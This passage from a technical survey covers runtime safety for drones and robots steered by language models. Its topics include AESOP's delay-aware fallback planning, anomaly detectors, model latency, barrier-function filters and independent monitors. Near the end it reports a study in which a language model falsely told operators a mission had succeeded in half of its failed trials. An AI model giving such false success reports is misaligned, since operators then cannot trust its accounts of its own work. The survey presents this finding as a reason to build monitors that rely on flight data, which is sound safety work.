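The fast check decides only whether a scene looks unfamiliar. An object detector lists what the camera sees, and a template turns the list into a short text that also states the drone's task. An embedding model, a language model that outputs a list of numbers instead of an answer, converts the text into a vector $e$. Texts with similar meanings tend to produce vectors that point in similar directions. Before the flight, engineers put $M$ scenes from earlier, uneventful flights through the same steps and store the resulting vectors $e_1,\dots,e_M$. The simplest score that Sinha and colleagues tried is

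$$
s(e)=-\max_{i}\frac{e_i^\top e}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e\rVert}.
$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which equals 1 when they point the same way. A score near −1 therefore means that the scene closely resembles at least one earlier scene, and a higher score means that nothing in the store comes close. The alarm sounds when $s(e)>\tau$, where the threshold $\tau$ comes from the stored scenes themselves:

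$$
\tau=\min\Bigl\{q:\ \tfrac1M\,\#\{i: s_{-i}(e_i)\le q\}\ \ge\ \alpha\Bigr\}.
$$

Here $s_{-i}(e_i)$ is the score of scene $i$ against all the other stored scenes, leaving out scene $i$ itself because it would match perfectly. With $\alpha=0.95$, the usual setting in the tests, about 5% of ordinary scenes score above the threshold and raise a false alarm.

Small embedding models do this well. On written descriptions of scenes that an air taxi might meet, a detector built on MPNet, a model with 110 million parameters, was 93% accurate. GPT-4 scored 75% when it answered at once and 86% when it reasoned in writing first. The comparison favours the detector because it could refer to records of earlier flights, which covered nearly every kind of ordinary object in the test. In a driving simulator, Sinha and colleagues removed from the detectors' records the ordinary scenes on routes where anomalies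 occurred. False alarms then rose from 5% to 19% for a detector that compared text and from 5% to 57% for one that compared images directly. A delivery company expanding into a new suburb could expect a similar rise until it had recorded enough flights there.

### Several plans that start the same way

An alarm means only that the scene is unusual. A slower language model then decides whether the drone should carry on or go to one of several recovery sets, and the controller has to keep those sets within reach until it answers. AESOP does this by planning several flights at once. In the notation of the earlier problem, slightly simplified, the controller solves

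$$
\begin{aligned}
\min\quad & C(x^0,u^0)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & x^i_0=\hat x,\quad x^i_{k+1}=f(x^i_k,u^i_k), && i\in\{0\}\cup\mathcal Y,\\
& x^i_k\in\mathcal X,\quad u^i_k\in\mathcal U, && i\in\{0\}\cup\mathcal Y,\\
& x^i_N\in\mathcal X_R^i, && i\in\mathcal Y,\\
& u^i_0=u^0_0, && i\in\mathcal Y,\\
& u^i_k=u^j_k,\quad k=0,\dots,K-1, && i,j\in\mathcal Y.
\end{aligned}
$$

Plan 0 is the nominal plan, which heads for the pad, and only its cost enters the objective. The set $\mathcal Y$ contains the fallbacks that the controller keeps available. Each fallback has its own recovery plan, which must end in the recovery set $\mathcal X_R^i$. The number $K$ is the longest time, in steps, that the language model may take to answer.

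The second-to-last line makes the nominal plan and all the recovery plans begin with the same step. The drone executes only that step before the controller plans again, so as it heads for the pad it is also starting every recovery plan. The last line makes the recovery plans identical for their first $K$ steps, which cover the longest time the language model might need, and lets them separate toward their different fallbacks only after that. Without this line, the plan for the lawn might turn left early on while the plan for the holding zone turned right, and the drone would have to choose between them before the answer came.

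Suppose the drone is flying at 3 metres per second, can accelerate or brake at 2 metres per second squared, and is 3 metres from the far edge of its holding zone. It needs 2.25 metres to stop, so it can still stop inside the zone. If it holds its speed for 1.5 seconds while waiting for the language model, it ends up 1.5 metres beyond the edge and needs more than 4 further seconds to return to the zone and stop there. A controller with a four-second horizon would reject any trunk that kept the drone at that speed for 1.5 seconds, so the drone would have to slow down before the answer arrived.

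AESOP's predecessor, fallback-safe MPC, had the shared first step but no trunk. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) presents the method for drones and aircraft whose camera-based perception may fail. An alarm triggers the fallback at once, so the controller does not have to plan for a delay. In one simulation, a drone crossed a road on which it was not allowed to land. The drone kept the landing area on the near side within reach, slowed down, and switched to the far side only when the controller found a feasible path across.

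### From alarm to decision over the yard

Suppose the delivery drone has two fallbacks, landing on the lawn and hovering in a holding zone above the drive. In normal flight, the controller looks for a set $\mathcal Y$ for which the problem has a solution, executes the first step and plans again. In Sinha and colleagues' simulations, the controller tried several combinations of at least two recovery sets and used the one whose nominal plan had the lowest objective value.

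The camera picks up smoke over the pad, and the alarm sounds. The system sends a description of the scene to the language model and fixes the list of fallbacks. At each step while it waits for the reply, the controller solves the problem again with the horizon and the trunk one step shorter. The drone still executes the first step of the nominal plan, so it makes whatever progress toward the pad still lets it reach both the lawn and the holding zone.

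If the language model classifies the smoke as harmless, perhaps from a neighbour's barbecue, the drone returns to normal flight. If the model selects the lawn, the controller drops the other plans and follows the lawn plan to the end.

### What the theorem guarantees

Sinha and colleagues proved that if the problem has a solution at the start for some set of fallbacks, three things follow:

1. The drone satisfies its state and input constraints at every step.
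2. At every step, the problem has a solution for at least one fallback.
3. If the language model picks fallback $y$ after an alarm at step $t_a$, the drone is inside $\mathcal X_R^y$ by step $t_a+N$ and stays there.

The proof extends the shifting argument for recursive feasibility. In normal flight, the drone has just executed the first step of every recovery plan. Each recovery set serves as the terminal set because some permitted input always keeps the drone inside it. The controller can therefore drop the executed step from every recovery plan and add such an input at the end.

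That is enough to solve the new problem with one fallback, but it may not be with two, because the old plans now share only their next $K-1$ steps and the new problem requires plans to share $K$. The theorem therefore guarantees only one fallback during normal flight. Over the yard, the alarm might sound when only the holding zone is available, even if the lawn would be better. In the experiments, however, several fallbacks remained available throughout.

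The waiting period is simpler because the horizon and the trunk both shrink by one at each step, so the rest of each old plan fits the new problem exactly. Every fallback available when the alarm sounded therefore stays available for $K$ steps.

All of this depends on the following assumptions.

- *Exact dynamics.* The model of motion must predict the next state without error, and the controller must know the current state. The formulation has no term for wind.
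- *A true upper bound on delay.* The answer must arrive within $K$ steps. The theorem does not cover a late answer.
- *Valid recovery sets.* The drone must be able to remain in each set indefinitely without breaking a constraint, and the set must still be safe when it gets there. A dog that wanders onto the lawn can invalidate the set in mid-flight.
- *Initial feasibility.* The drone must start from a state with at least one recovery set in reach.

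Fallback-safe MPC relaxes the first assumption by planning for every disturbance and estimation error within stated bounds, which makes the flight more cautious. AESOP dropped this protection when it added the trunk, but a designer could probably combine the two.

The proof does not depend on the language model's judgment. The theorem would hold just as well if a program picked a fallback at random within $K$ steps. The theorem also does not cover whether the alarm sounds when it should.

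### Simulated and real flights

Sinha and colleagues simulated 500 flights in which a dangerous anomaly appeared at a random moment. The drone had four possible landing areas: two grassy fields, a rooftop and a car park. The controller planned 4 seconds ahead and allowed 1.5 seconds for the language model's answer. A flight succeeded if the drone reached the area the language model chose.

| Method | While waiting for the answer | Successful recovery |
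|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MPC | Flies on with no recovery plan | 15% |
| Fallback-safe MPC, adapted | Keeps recovery plans but flies on as normal | 23% |
| AESOP | Keeps every fallback on the list within reach | 100% |

The adapted fallback-safe MPC did badly because its list of reachable areas changed while it waited for the language model. In one example, the drone could reach the fields when the alarm sounded, but 1.5 seconds later it could reach only the rooftop and the car park. The language model chose a field, and the drone came down in an unsafe area on the way.

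The theorem predicts AESOP's perfect score, since the simulation kept the delay within the bound. The result shows that the software works as designed and that ignoring the delay can be disastrous. It gives little evidence of how often a real drone would recover, and no evidence of whether the chosen area was the right one.

A more revealing comparison would have been with a drone that heads to a recovery set as soon as the alarm sounds, as in the original fallback-safe MPC. Under the same assumptions, that drone would also have reached safety every time without a language model, but it would have abandoned the delivery whenever something harmless looked unfamiliar. The language model reduces the number of abandoned deliveries and chooses a more suitable fallback, but it introduces the risk of dismissing a justified alarm.

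The team then flew a real quadrotor indoors. It was meant to land on a red box amid clutter such as a bicycle tyre and a football, with a blue box and a holding zone as fallbacks. The quadrotor landed on the red box when it was clear, diverted to the blue box when another drone occupied the red one, and went to the holding zone when drones occupied both. An unfamiliar keyboard on the floor set off the alarm, but the language model classified it as irrelevant, and the quadrotor continued to the red box.

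These flights were demonstrations and did not measure a success rate. They also broke the assumption of exact dynamics. Close to the blue box, air from the rotors pushed the drone upward, an effect the controller's model ignored, and the motion-capture system tracking it had a blind spot there. The drone hopped before it landed. The hop did no harm at a maximum speed of 1 metre per second, but the theorem did not guarantee that it would be harmless.

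### How long the language model takes

The controller itself is fast. Sinha and colleagues measured each component on the quadrotor's onboard computer, with the two GPT models running remotely.

| Component | Mean time (seconds) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the MPC problem | 0.023 | 0.019 |
| Object detector (OWL-ViT) | 0.025 | 0.002 |
| Small embedding model (MPNet) | 0.028 | 0.005 |
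| Larger embedding model (Mistral) | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo with written reasoning | 3.10 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4 with written reasoning | 18.88 | 3.92 |

The detector and the controller could comfortably run together about ten times a second. The difficulty is the language model's delay, shown in the last row. The simulations allowed the model 1.5 seconds, which is consistent with another group's measurements of GPT-4 under short, conversational prompting. With written reasoning, GPT-4 took 18.88 seconds on average, more than twelve times as long. A drone flying at 2.5 metres per second covers 47 metres in that time. The theorem requires an upper bound on the delay, which must be higher than the average. The simulated controller planned only 4 seconds ahead, so it could not have accommodated such a wait.

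Written reasoning matters because it produced the best decisions in a test where language models judged whether anomalies in air-taxi scenes called for a fallback.

| Model | Dangerous anomalies caught | Harmless anomalies that triggered a fallback | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 52% | 46% | 52% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97% | 54% | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo with written reasoning | 82% | 28% | 77% |
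| GPT-4 | 65% | 6% | 79% |
| GPT-4 with written reasoning | 89% | 10% | 90% |

No single configuration had both the short delay of the simulations and the 90% accuracy of the best model. For the real flights, the team used GPT-3.5 Turbo with written reasoning, which answers faster but dismissed 18% of the dangerous anomalies in this test.

They set the hardware bound $K$ by querying GPT-3.5 Turbo 500 times with the prompt from the experiment. They chose 4.3 seconds because 95% of the answers arrived within that time. No answer came late during the flights, but a 95% cutoff means that about one query in twenty takes longer, so the chance of at least one late answer over ten independent alarms is about 40%. The guarantee on hardware is therefore probabilistic, and it holds only while the network performs as it did during the measurements.

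Sinha and colleagues do not specify how the system should respond to a late answer. Since every listed fallback is still reachable at step $K$, a timer could commit the drone to a preselected one, such as the holding zone. This would preserve the physical guarantee but would not ensure a sensible choice, which was the reason for consulting the language model.

Newer models are not necessarily faster. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) reports harbour tests for an autonomous boat in which GPT-5 took an average of 59 seconds at its highest reasoning setting and about 7 seconds at its lowest.

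### Whether the drone has to hover

Cai and colleagues argue in the LLM-Land paper that AESOP is inefficient because its drone must hover until the language model answers. The reported flights do not support this. In one simulated flight, the drone averaged about 2.5 metres per second, including the wait, during which it descended and slowed but did not stop. On hardware, it slowed when it saw the keyboard and sped up again after the answer. When it found the red box occupied, it pulled back toward its fallbacks.

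The trunk can be any path from which all the listed fallbacks remain reachable. Hovering is one such path, but the optimization problem does not require it.

The objection becomes stronger as the delay grows. If the lawn lies to the left and the holding zone to the right, a drone can fly forward for a second or two and still reach either, but to keep both options open for 19 seconds, it has in practice to circle or hover between them. False alarms also slow the drone down for scenes that turn out to be ordinary. Cai and colleagues prefer to shorten the delay by running a much smaller language model on board, but that model depends heavily on a short caption of the scene.

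### Whether the alarm sounds

If the detector misses the smoke, the language model is never queried and the drone lands on the burning pad while satisfying every constraint. For the hardware flights, Sinha and colleagues set the threshold to catch at least 90% of the staged anomalies in a calibration set. If a detector caught 90% of dangerous scenes and GPT-3.5 Turbo then recognized 82% of those, the system would respond to about 74% of them. This is a rough illustration, because the two rates come from different tests and the errors may not be independent.

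Fallback-safe MPC has a stronger answer for a narrower problem. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone calibrate the alarm on recorded perception failures with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past errors into a bound on future ones. With $n$ recorded failures and a chosen risk $\delta$, the probability that the system obeys its constraints throughout a run is at least

$$
1-\delta-\frac{1}{n+1}-d .
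$$

The last term, $d$, measures how much the conditions at the time of a failure differ between calibration and deployment. If the conditions are the same, $d$ is zero, and engineers who want a total risk of 1% need at least 100 recorded failures. They can collect failures caused by rain on a runway camera by running trials in the rain, but they cannot run trials for hazards that nobody has foreseen. Catching such hazards was the reason for using a general language model, and for them $d$ is unknown and may be large.

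### Whether the choice is right

The accuracy figures for AESOP cover only the decision to continue or fall back. Christensen and colleagues tested a vision-language model on the harder question of which fallback to choose. They adapted AESOP's fast and slow stages to a small harbour vessel. Until a human operator takes over, the model either picks a short manoeuvre from numbered paths drawn on the camera image or holds the boat in place.

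The test used 40 harbour scenes containing a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire or a warning sign. An image generator had added the fires and signs. At least eleven people judged which manoeuvres were acceptable in each scene. The best model was GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, with a majority vote over three answers. It chose an acceptable manoeuvre in 68% of scenes (95% confidence interval 52% to 80%) and took about 16 seconds. Always holding position would have been acceptable in 45% of scenes, and always taking the path furthest to starboard in 50%. The language model probably helps, but 40 scenes are too few to say by how much.

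The models described hazards better than they acted on them. The best of them averaged 0.87 out of 1 for describing the hazard, its implications and a sensible response, but often failed to turn that understanding into a specific path. They were also much better at obvious dangers. Of the answers about diver's flags, 64% fell in the lowest quarter of all scores, compared with 1.4% of the answers about fires. Burning landing pads, the standard example in this field, may be among the easiest hazards for a language model to recognize, so a washing line or a child's paddling pool would be a better test.

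### Finding fallbacks before the alarm

A year later, three of AESOP's six authors presented FORTRESS, the system in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* that finds and stores landing sites during normal flight. They objected that engineers had to define AESOP's recovery sets by hand, and that its recovery plans avoided physical obstacles but not places dangerous for other reasons. In a simulated city, a planner based on AESOP flew the drone close to a rooftop party and to a fire engine surrounded by traffic cones.

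FORTRESS does the slow reasoning before the alarm sounds. A language model lists ways the flight could go wrong, such as "near human" or "high temperature", and an embedding model measures how similar each part of the scene is to the items on the list. AESOP's detector looks for scenes unlike past ones, whereas this one looks for resemblance to a known danger, and it can tell an empty ladder from one with a person on it. When the alarm sounds, the planner finds a route around the dangerous regions to a stored site. FORTRESS produced safe plans in more than 90% of the simulated cases.

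The language models' queries took between 3.7 and 15.7 seconds, but they ran in advance. After the alarm, the hazard check took 0.011 seconds and the search for a path averaged 1.28 seconds. This is a large improvement, but a drone at 2.5 metres per second covers 3.2 metres during the search. Because FORTRESS begins the search only after the alarm, it lacks AESOP's assurance that at least one fallback is already within reach. Combining the two would mean running AESOP's tree of plans toward the sites that FORTRESS stored.

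FORTRESS is also limited by its list of dangers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review of such monitors, describes the method as treating a fallback as safe if it is not close to a known failure state, so a hazard unlike anything on the list can go undetected. Accuracy also depends on the embedding model. On data from a walking robot in a room under construction, balanced accuracy, which weights safe and unsafe scenes equally, was 90% with one embedding model and 66% with another.

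### Decisions that expire

Even an answer that arrives on time is based on the scene as it was when the alarm sounded. If the language model picks the lawn and children run onto it during the wait, AESOP has no step that cancels the choice. *Steins;Gate Drive* (Qiu and Schotten, 2026) addresses this problem in simulated motorway driving. The language model picks one of several predicted futures, and its choice comes with an expiry time, conditions that must remain true, conditions that cancel it, and a fallback action. One condition might require a gap of at least 12 metres to the car in front. A program checks the conditions at every step without consulting the language model.

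Qiu and Schotten report that the "effective lag" of GPT-5.4 mini fell from 3.07 seconds to about zero when each decision stayed valid for 4 seconds instead of 1. A call still took about 4 seconds, but each decision now lasted long enough to cover the next call. On a real road, the decision would still rest on a scene that was several seconds old, so safety would depend on the conditions. There were no collisions in ten 20-step runs per setting, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%. The design also has no theorem like AESOP's to prove that the fallback action will still be safe when a condition fails.

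*Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2026) uses no reserved fallback. Its pavement robot never pauses to wait for its vision-language model. A fast planner proposes new paths five to twenty times a second, and paths that resemble the model's last choice score better. The weight of that preference falls as $e^{-\Delta t/\tau_d}$, where $\Delta t$ is the age of the advice and $\tau_d$ is typically 3 to 5 seconds. In simulation, the robot succeeded in more than 80% of runs with a delay of 5 seconds. When it simply held to the last choice, performance collapsed at delays beyond 2 seconds.

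This works well for advice about which side of a junction to take, which stays valid for a while and does little harm if the robot ignores it. It is less suitable for a warning that the pad is on fire, which should not lose influence after 5 seconds. Peng and colleagues consider any choice safe by construction. They reason that the planner has already checked each path for collisions. But they trained the planner to avoid obstacles without proving that it does, and they built the system partly because the planner's own first choice sometimes sent the robot toward pedestrians.

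## The case for independent safety checks

In some of the systems described so far, a language model could weaken the limits meant to contain it. The race car's model could cut the safety margin at the edge of the track to zero, and the model in LanguageMPC could make the controller ignore a vehicle. Engineers who hold the third view conclude that neither the language model nor any planner it can influence should make the final decision on safety. They put a separate check between the planner and the motors. It takes in the drone's state and the proposed command, and blocks or changes any command that would break one of a few fixed limits.

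Independent safety checks are older than language models. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 flight over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system called Auto GCAS predicted a collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the desert.

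Auto GCAS worked without modeling the pilot, and supporters of independent checks want a check that works without modeling the language model. If the check depends only on the machine's state and the command, engineers can verify it once and keep using it when they replace the language model. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the verification gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex. They also warn that such a check should add to engineers' confidence in the main controller, not substitute for it.

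### How a barrier function limits a command

Many safety filters rest on a control barrier function, which Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, explain in detail. The designer chooses a function $h(x)$ of the state that is positive when the drone is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The safe set is

$$
\mathcal C=\{x : h(x)\ge 0\}.
$$

The aim is that a drone that starts in $\mathcal C$ never leaves it. The filter therefore limits how fast $h$ may fall. With a rate constant $\gamma>0$, a command $u$ is acceptable if

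$$
\dot h(x,u)\ \ge\ -\gamma\,h(x),
$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$. The drone may use up its margin, but only at a rate proportional to what is left, and at the boundary it may use up no more. The function $h$ counts as a control barrier function only if some permitted command satisfies this condition in every state under consideration. Ames and colleagues also allow more general curves in place of $\gamma h$.

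When the planner proposes a command $u_{\text{des}}$, the filter looks for the closest acceptable one:

$$
\min_{u\in\mathcal U}\ \tfrac12\lVert u-u_{\text{des}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u)\ge-\gamma h(x).
$$

For most vehicles, $\dot h$ depends linearly on the command, so this is a small problem with one linear constraint. It has no horizon, and a modest onboard computer can solve it at every control step.

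Suppose a drone directly controls its speed, is 4 metres from a wall and must stay at least 1 metre away. If $d$ is the distance to the wall, then $h=d-1=3$. Flying toward the wall at speed $v$ reduces $h$ at the rate $v$, so with a rate constant of 1 per second the condition becomes $-v\ge-3$. This limits the approach speed to 3 metres per second. The filter therefore reduces a planned speed of 5 metres per second to 3 and leaves a planned speed of 2 unchanged.

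| Distance to wall (m) | Margin $h$ (m) | Fastest permitted approach (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | must retreat at 0.2 or faster |

A drone that always flies at the limit has a margin of $3e^{-t}$ metres after $t$ seconds. That is 1.1 metres after one second and 0.15 after three, and it never reaches zero. The same condition also makes the drone back away if a gust pushes it past the boundary, as the last row shows.

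Real drones cannot change speed instantly, and the example is unsafe for a drone with weak brakes. At 3 metres per second, with braking of at most 1 metre per second squared, the drone needs 4.5 metres to stop. Even if it braked fully from 4 metres away, it would hit the wall at 1 metre per second. The designer has to put braking into the barrier function itself. For a drone that is approaching the wall and can brake at up to $b$, a suitable choice, adapted from an example by Hobbs and colleagues, is

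$$
h=2b\,(d-1)-v^2 .
$$

With $b=1$, the drone may fly at no more than about 2.4 metres per second when it is 4 metres from the wall.

That function is easy to find because there is one wall and one direction of travel. But building a valid barrier function for a general nonlinear machine with limited inputs is still an open problem, according to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026).

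### Switching to a trusted backup

A filter adjusts commands, whereas runtime assurance in its classic form, the Simplex architecture, replaces them. (Hobbs and colleagues use the term for both.) It has a monitor that watches for trouble, a backup controller that engineers trust, and a rule for switching between the main controller and the backup. One version of the rule is

$$
u=\begin{cases}u_{\text{des}} & \text{if } F(x,u_{\text{des}})\in\mathcal S,\\ u_{\text b}(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}
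$$

Here $F$ predicts the state one step ahead, $u_{\text b}$ is the backup's command, and $\mathcal S$ is a set of states in which the backup can keep the drone indefinitely without breaking a limit. The drone takes the proposed step only if the backup could still keep it safe afterwards. If the designer cannot work out $\mathcal S$ in advance, the monitor can simulate the backup from the predicted state and check that the drone stays within the limits and ends in a recovery set. This is similar to the reasoning behind recursive feasibility, except that the fallback plan comes from a separate program.

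The backup can be much simpler than the system it replaces. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the backup need not do the same job. For the delivery drone, it could be a short program that makes the drone brake and hover in the holding zone. The program would not deliver parcels, but engineers might be able to prove how it behaves.

If the backup controller hands control back as soon as the drone is inside the safe set, the main controller may push the drone straight out again, causing the two controllers to alternate many times a second. This chatter wears out motors and makes the flight jerky. Designers can prevent it by latching, which keeps the backup in control until a separate condition holds. Auto GCAS, for instance, keeps control until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

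Unnecessary interventions can also lead people to switch a safety system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch off Auto GCAS, which automatically steers an aircraft away from the ground. Its designers therefore ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. In a 1995 study, pilots dived toward the ground and started a recovery when they felt they had to. The designers used the results to decide that an automatic recovery would not count as a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

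### What a monitor for a language model must do

In *Safe Experimentation with LLM-Controlled UAVs*, Harris (2025) put a language model in charge of a small drone, with a runtime assurance module beneath it, to find out what engineers should require of each. The module kept the drone out of restricted zones that were active only at certain times, steered it around an uncooperative aircraft, and supervised a search directed by the language model. In a narrow air corridor, it made many small corrections to the drone's path.

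Harris reports no violations but gives no number of trials, and co-founded the company that makes the module. The list of requirements is more useful than the results. For the module, it includes the following:

- *Proven recovery actions.* Engineers must prove that each recovery brings the drone to a safe state for the type of violation it handles. Climbing may be right above a hillside and wrong beneath another aircraft.
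- *Bounded reaction time.* Monitoring and switching must finish within a known time. AESOP needed such a bound for a language model, but here it applies only to a small conventional program.
- *No rapid toggling.* Frequent switching could destabilize the drone or annoy its operators.
- *Little interference, and a record of it.* The module should preserve the mission where it can, and log each intervention with the limit that triggered it.

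Harris also sets requirements for the language model. It must issue commands in a formal format, account for known no-fly zones and handle cases where the module rejects a command. If the model keeps repeating a rejected command, the drone stays safe but can't carry out its task.

### Correcting a drone dance

*SwarmGPT* (Schuck, Dahanaggamaarachchi and colleagues, 2025) uses a filter to make a language model's choreography safe for drones to fly. GPT-4 receives a song's beat times, loudness and chords. It either writes coordinates for every drone at each beat or combines 12 prepared movements, such as a wave or a spiral. The filter then computes paths that pass through the chosen positions at the right times while staying inside the arena and within limits on speed and thrust. It also keeps an ellipsoidal space clear around each drone, partly because the air one drone pushes down can disturb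 another below it.

This filter is itself a form of MPC that replans eight times a second, and it uses no barrier function. It counts as an independent check because the language model supplies the dance but cannot change the limits.

To test the choreographer, Schuck and colleagues generated 15 performances at each swarm size, three for each of five songs. When GPT-4 wrote coordinates, about half of the designs for 10 drones were valid. Fewer than 20% were valid for 50 drones, and none were as swarms grew further. With prepared movements, the share of valid designs fell from around 85% to about 65%, where it stayed for swarms of up to 200. Allowing GPT-4 two attempts to correct its errors raised that share to between 85 and 100%. A design counted as valid if its syntax was correct and it never sent two drones to the same place at once; the percentages do not measure collisions.

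In simulations with and without the filter, it prevented collisions that the raw choreography would have caused. Over 15 performances with 20 drones, its corrections were small, averaging 8.5 centimetres when GPT-4 used prepared movements and 23 centimetres when it wrote coordinates. The calculation took 2.9 milliseconds per drone for 10 drones and 23.1 for 200. Schuck and colleagues warn that in larger swarms an infeasible dance may keep the filter from converging.

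They also flew up to 20 real drones, tracking each one with motion-capture cameras. They computed the paths before take-off, so the flights did not test whether the filter could respond to a surprise. An arena that contains only drones with known plans is also much easier than a yard. The result supports only the claim that a filter can make an unreliable plan flyable without changing it much, provided the original plan is fairly sensible.

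### Checks between a language model and an autopilot

*Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* describes a more direct test that treats the language model as an untrusted commander. The model requests actions such as taking off or flying to a point, and a server examines each request before anything reaches the autopilot. The server checks who sent the request, what state the drone is in and how often commands are arriving. It also enforces limits on altitude, speed and coordinates, and a geofence (a boundary the drone may not cross). If the checks hit an internal error, the server blocks the command, but commands to land or return home remain available.

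The researchers ran 937 tests of individual functions, 116 tests of the server with simulated autopilots, and 29 cases of deliberate misuse. Then they had eleven language models fly simulated missions. One mission called for sending the drone to a point 50 kilometres away, far outside the fence. In 110 trials, the models declined 48 times and issued the command 62 times. The server blocked all 62 commands. With a similar open-source server that has no fence, the drone left the permitted zone in 9 of 30 trials.

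The limits that the language model could not change held in every trial of the study, but the one safeguard that relied on it failed in at least one.

Sixty-two refusals in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5% if each trial is an independent draw, but that bound is probably too pessimistic because the fence compares coordinates and always gives the same answer to the same command. Programming errors are a more realistic concern. The researchers found some in their own safety layer, including a ceiling check that could have hidden a breach of the fence. They fixed it, but they wrote all the tests themselves and have not formally verified the checks. The fence also covers only two dimensions, and commands sent by another program bypass the server.

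The design also lacks the recovery function that runtime assurance normally includes, because in most cases the server rejects a bad command but does not take over a drone that is already in trouble. The researchers flew real drones only in netted cages, at no more than 2 metres per second, with a safety pilot holding a switch that could cut the motors.

The monitor should also be separate because the language model can wrongly report success to the operator. It did so in 62 of the study's 124 failed trials. In one case, it declared the mission complete while also reporting that the drone was 1,209 metres from its launch point. A monitor that relied on the model's reports would have missed half of the failures, so the monitor has to use flight data.

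### When the language model writes the limits

A safety check that uses a barrier function is not independent if a language model decides what goes into the function. *Safety Aware Task Planning via Large Language Models in Robotics* (Khan, Andrev and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called SAFER, in which one language model plans a task for several robots and a second reviews the plan for hazards. The models also produce a list of constraints, which a program translates into barrier functions. A filter enforces these along with fixed limits on joints and motors.

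This lets the filter handle restrictions that nobody programmed in advance. But like the planner that relied on a language model's list of obstacles, it cannot protect the robot from an obstacle that the models leave out.

Khan and colleagues tested the planning stage on 40 tasks in five scenes, using another language model to count safety violations against 15 criteria. The reviewer reduced the count in every scene, but the plans still averaged about 17 to 20 violations per task with GPT-4o and 6 to 13 with DeepSeek-R1. A language model reviewer can evidently improve a plan, but those numbers are far too high for it to be the final safety check.

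### Rules about the order of events

The delivery drone should not descend below 5 metres until a check has shown that the pad is clear. A limit on position alone cannot express this, because the same altitude is forbidden before the check and allowed after it. Linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, can:

$$
\neg\,\text{low}\ \ \mathbf W\ \ \text{clear}.
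$$

The symbol $\neg$ means "not", and $\mathbf W$ means that the left side must stay true until the right side becomes true, or for ever if it never does. Software can translate the rule into a small state machine that starts in a waiting state, moves to a permitted state when the pad check passes, and signals a violation if the drone goes low first. Before take-off, the monitor can step through the language model's plan and reject it if the actions are in the wrong order. During the flight, it can block the command to descend.

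Rules that require something to happen eventually are harder to check. No finite stretch of flight can prove that a drone will never return home, so designers usually add a deadline. Khan and colleagues object that earlier systems based on temporal logic poorly handled changing surroundings and several people who need different protection.

Monitors of this kind suit high-level decisions because a sequence of commands can be safe at every moment and still make the mission fail. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) checks whether a high-level command leaves a car able to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) proposes monitoring the joint behaviour of surveillance drones, because no single drone can detect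 whether the swarm has overspent a shared budget. *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded AI Reasoning* (2025) applies the idea to search and rescue, using a program with probabilities and resource estimates to check a language model's conclusions from clues on the ground.

### Hazards missing from the check

Like the controller in the first view, a filter covers only the hazards written into it, so it would still let the drone land on a burning pad. Errors in the positions it receives also carry over into its checks. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, therefore calls for monitors that check whether the filter's assumptions still hold, such as whether its sensor data are up to date.

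One reply is to let the filter accept restrictions in words. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a single filter, trained in advance, that adapts to the current instruction without anyone computing a new safe set each time. An operator could then ask a drone to keep away from smoke. But the filter has learned what counts as "smoke", and nobody can prove that it learned this correctly the way they can prove the stopping distance from a wall.

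A more cautious approach is to keep the physical limits fixed and let a language model only tighten them, as in LLM-Land. This seems better for a yard, although it relies on the language model, the less reliable part of the system, to handle the fire.

### Safe but stuck

A filter can also keep a robot safe but stop it from completing its task. Suppose the drone's destination is directly behind a fence and the planner keeps commanding it to fly straight ahead. The filter reduces the forward speed to zero at the edge of the margin. The command has no sideways component, so the drone hovers there until its battery runs low.

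Xue and Figueroa (2025), in *No Undesirable Equilibria, No Collisions*, tested two standard barrier-function filters on a real wheeled robot. In one experiment, a person walked around trying to block the robot's way, and in the other, the robot had to escape from a C-shaped cluster of obstacles. They ran each filter five times in each experiment. In all 20 runs, the robot avoided collisions but failed to reach its goal.

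They then added a constraint that guides the robot along the edge of an obstacle instead of only holding it back. With the modified filters, the robot again had no collisions and reached its goal in 19 of 20 runs. The objection therefore applies more to the simplest filters than to filters in general. But motion-capture cameras supplied the positions of the robot and the people, and the proof that the robot reaches its goal excludes cases where the constraints conflict.

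### When the filter has no answer or contradicts the planner

Such contradictions can arise with just two obstacles. Suppose a drone in a passage has a margin of 0.5 metres both to a wall ahead and to a person approaching from behind at 2 metres per second. With a rate constant of 1 per second, the first barrier limits the drone's forward speed to 0.5 metres per second, while the second requires at least 1.5. Moving sideways does not at first change either distance, so the filter has no solution.

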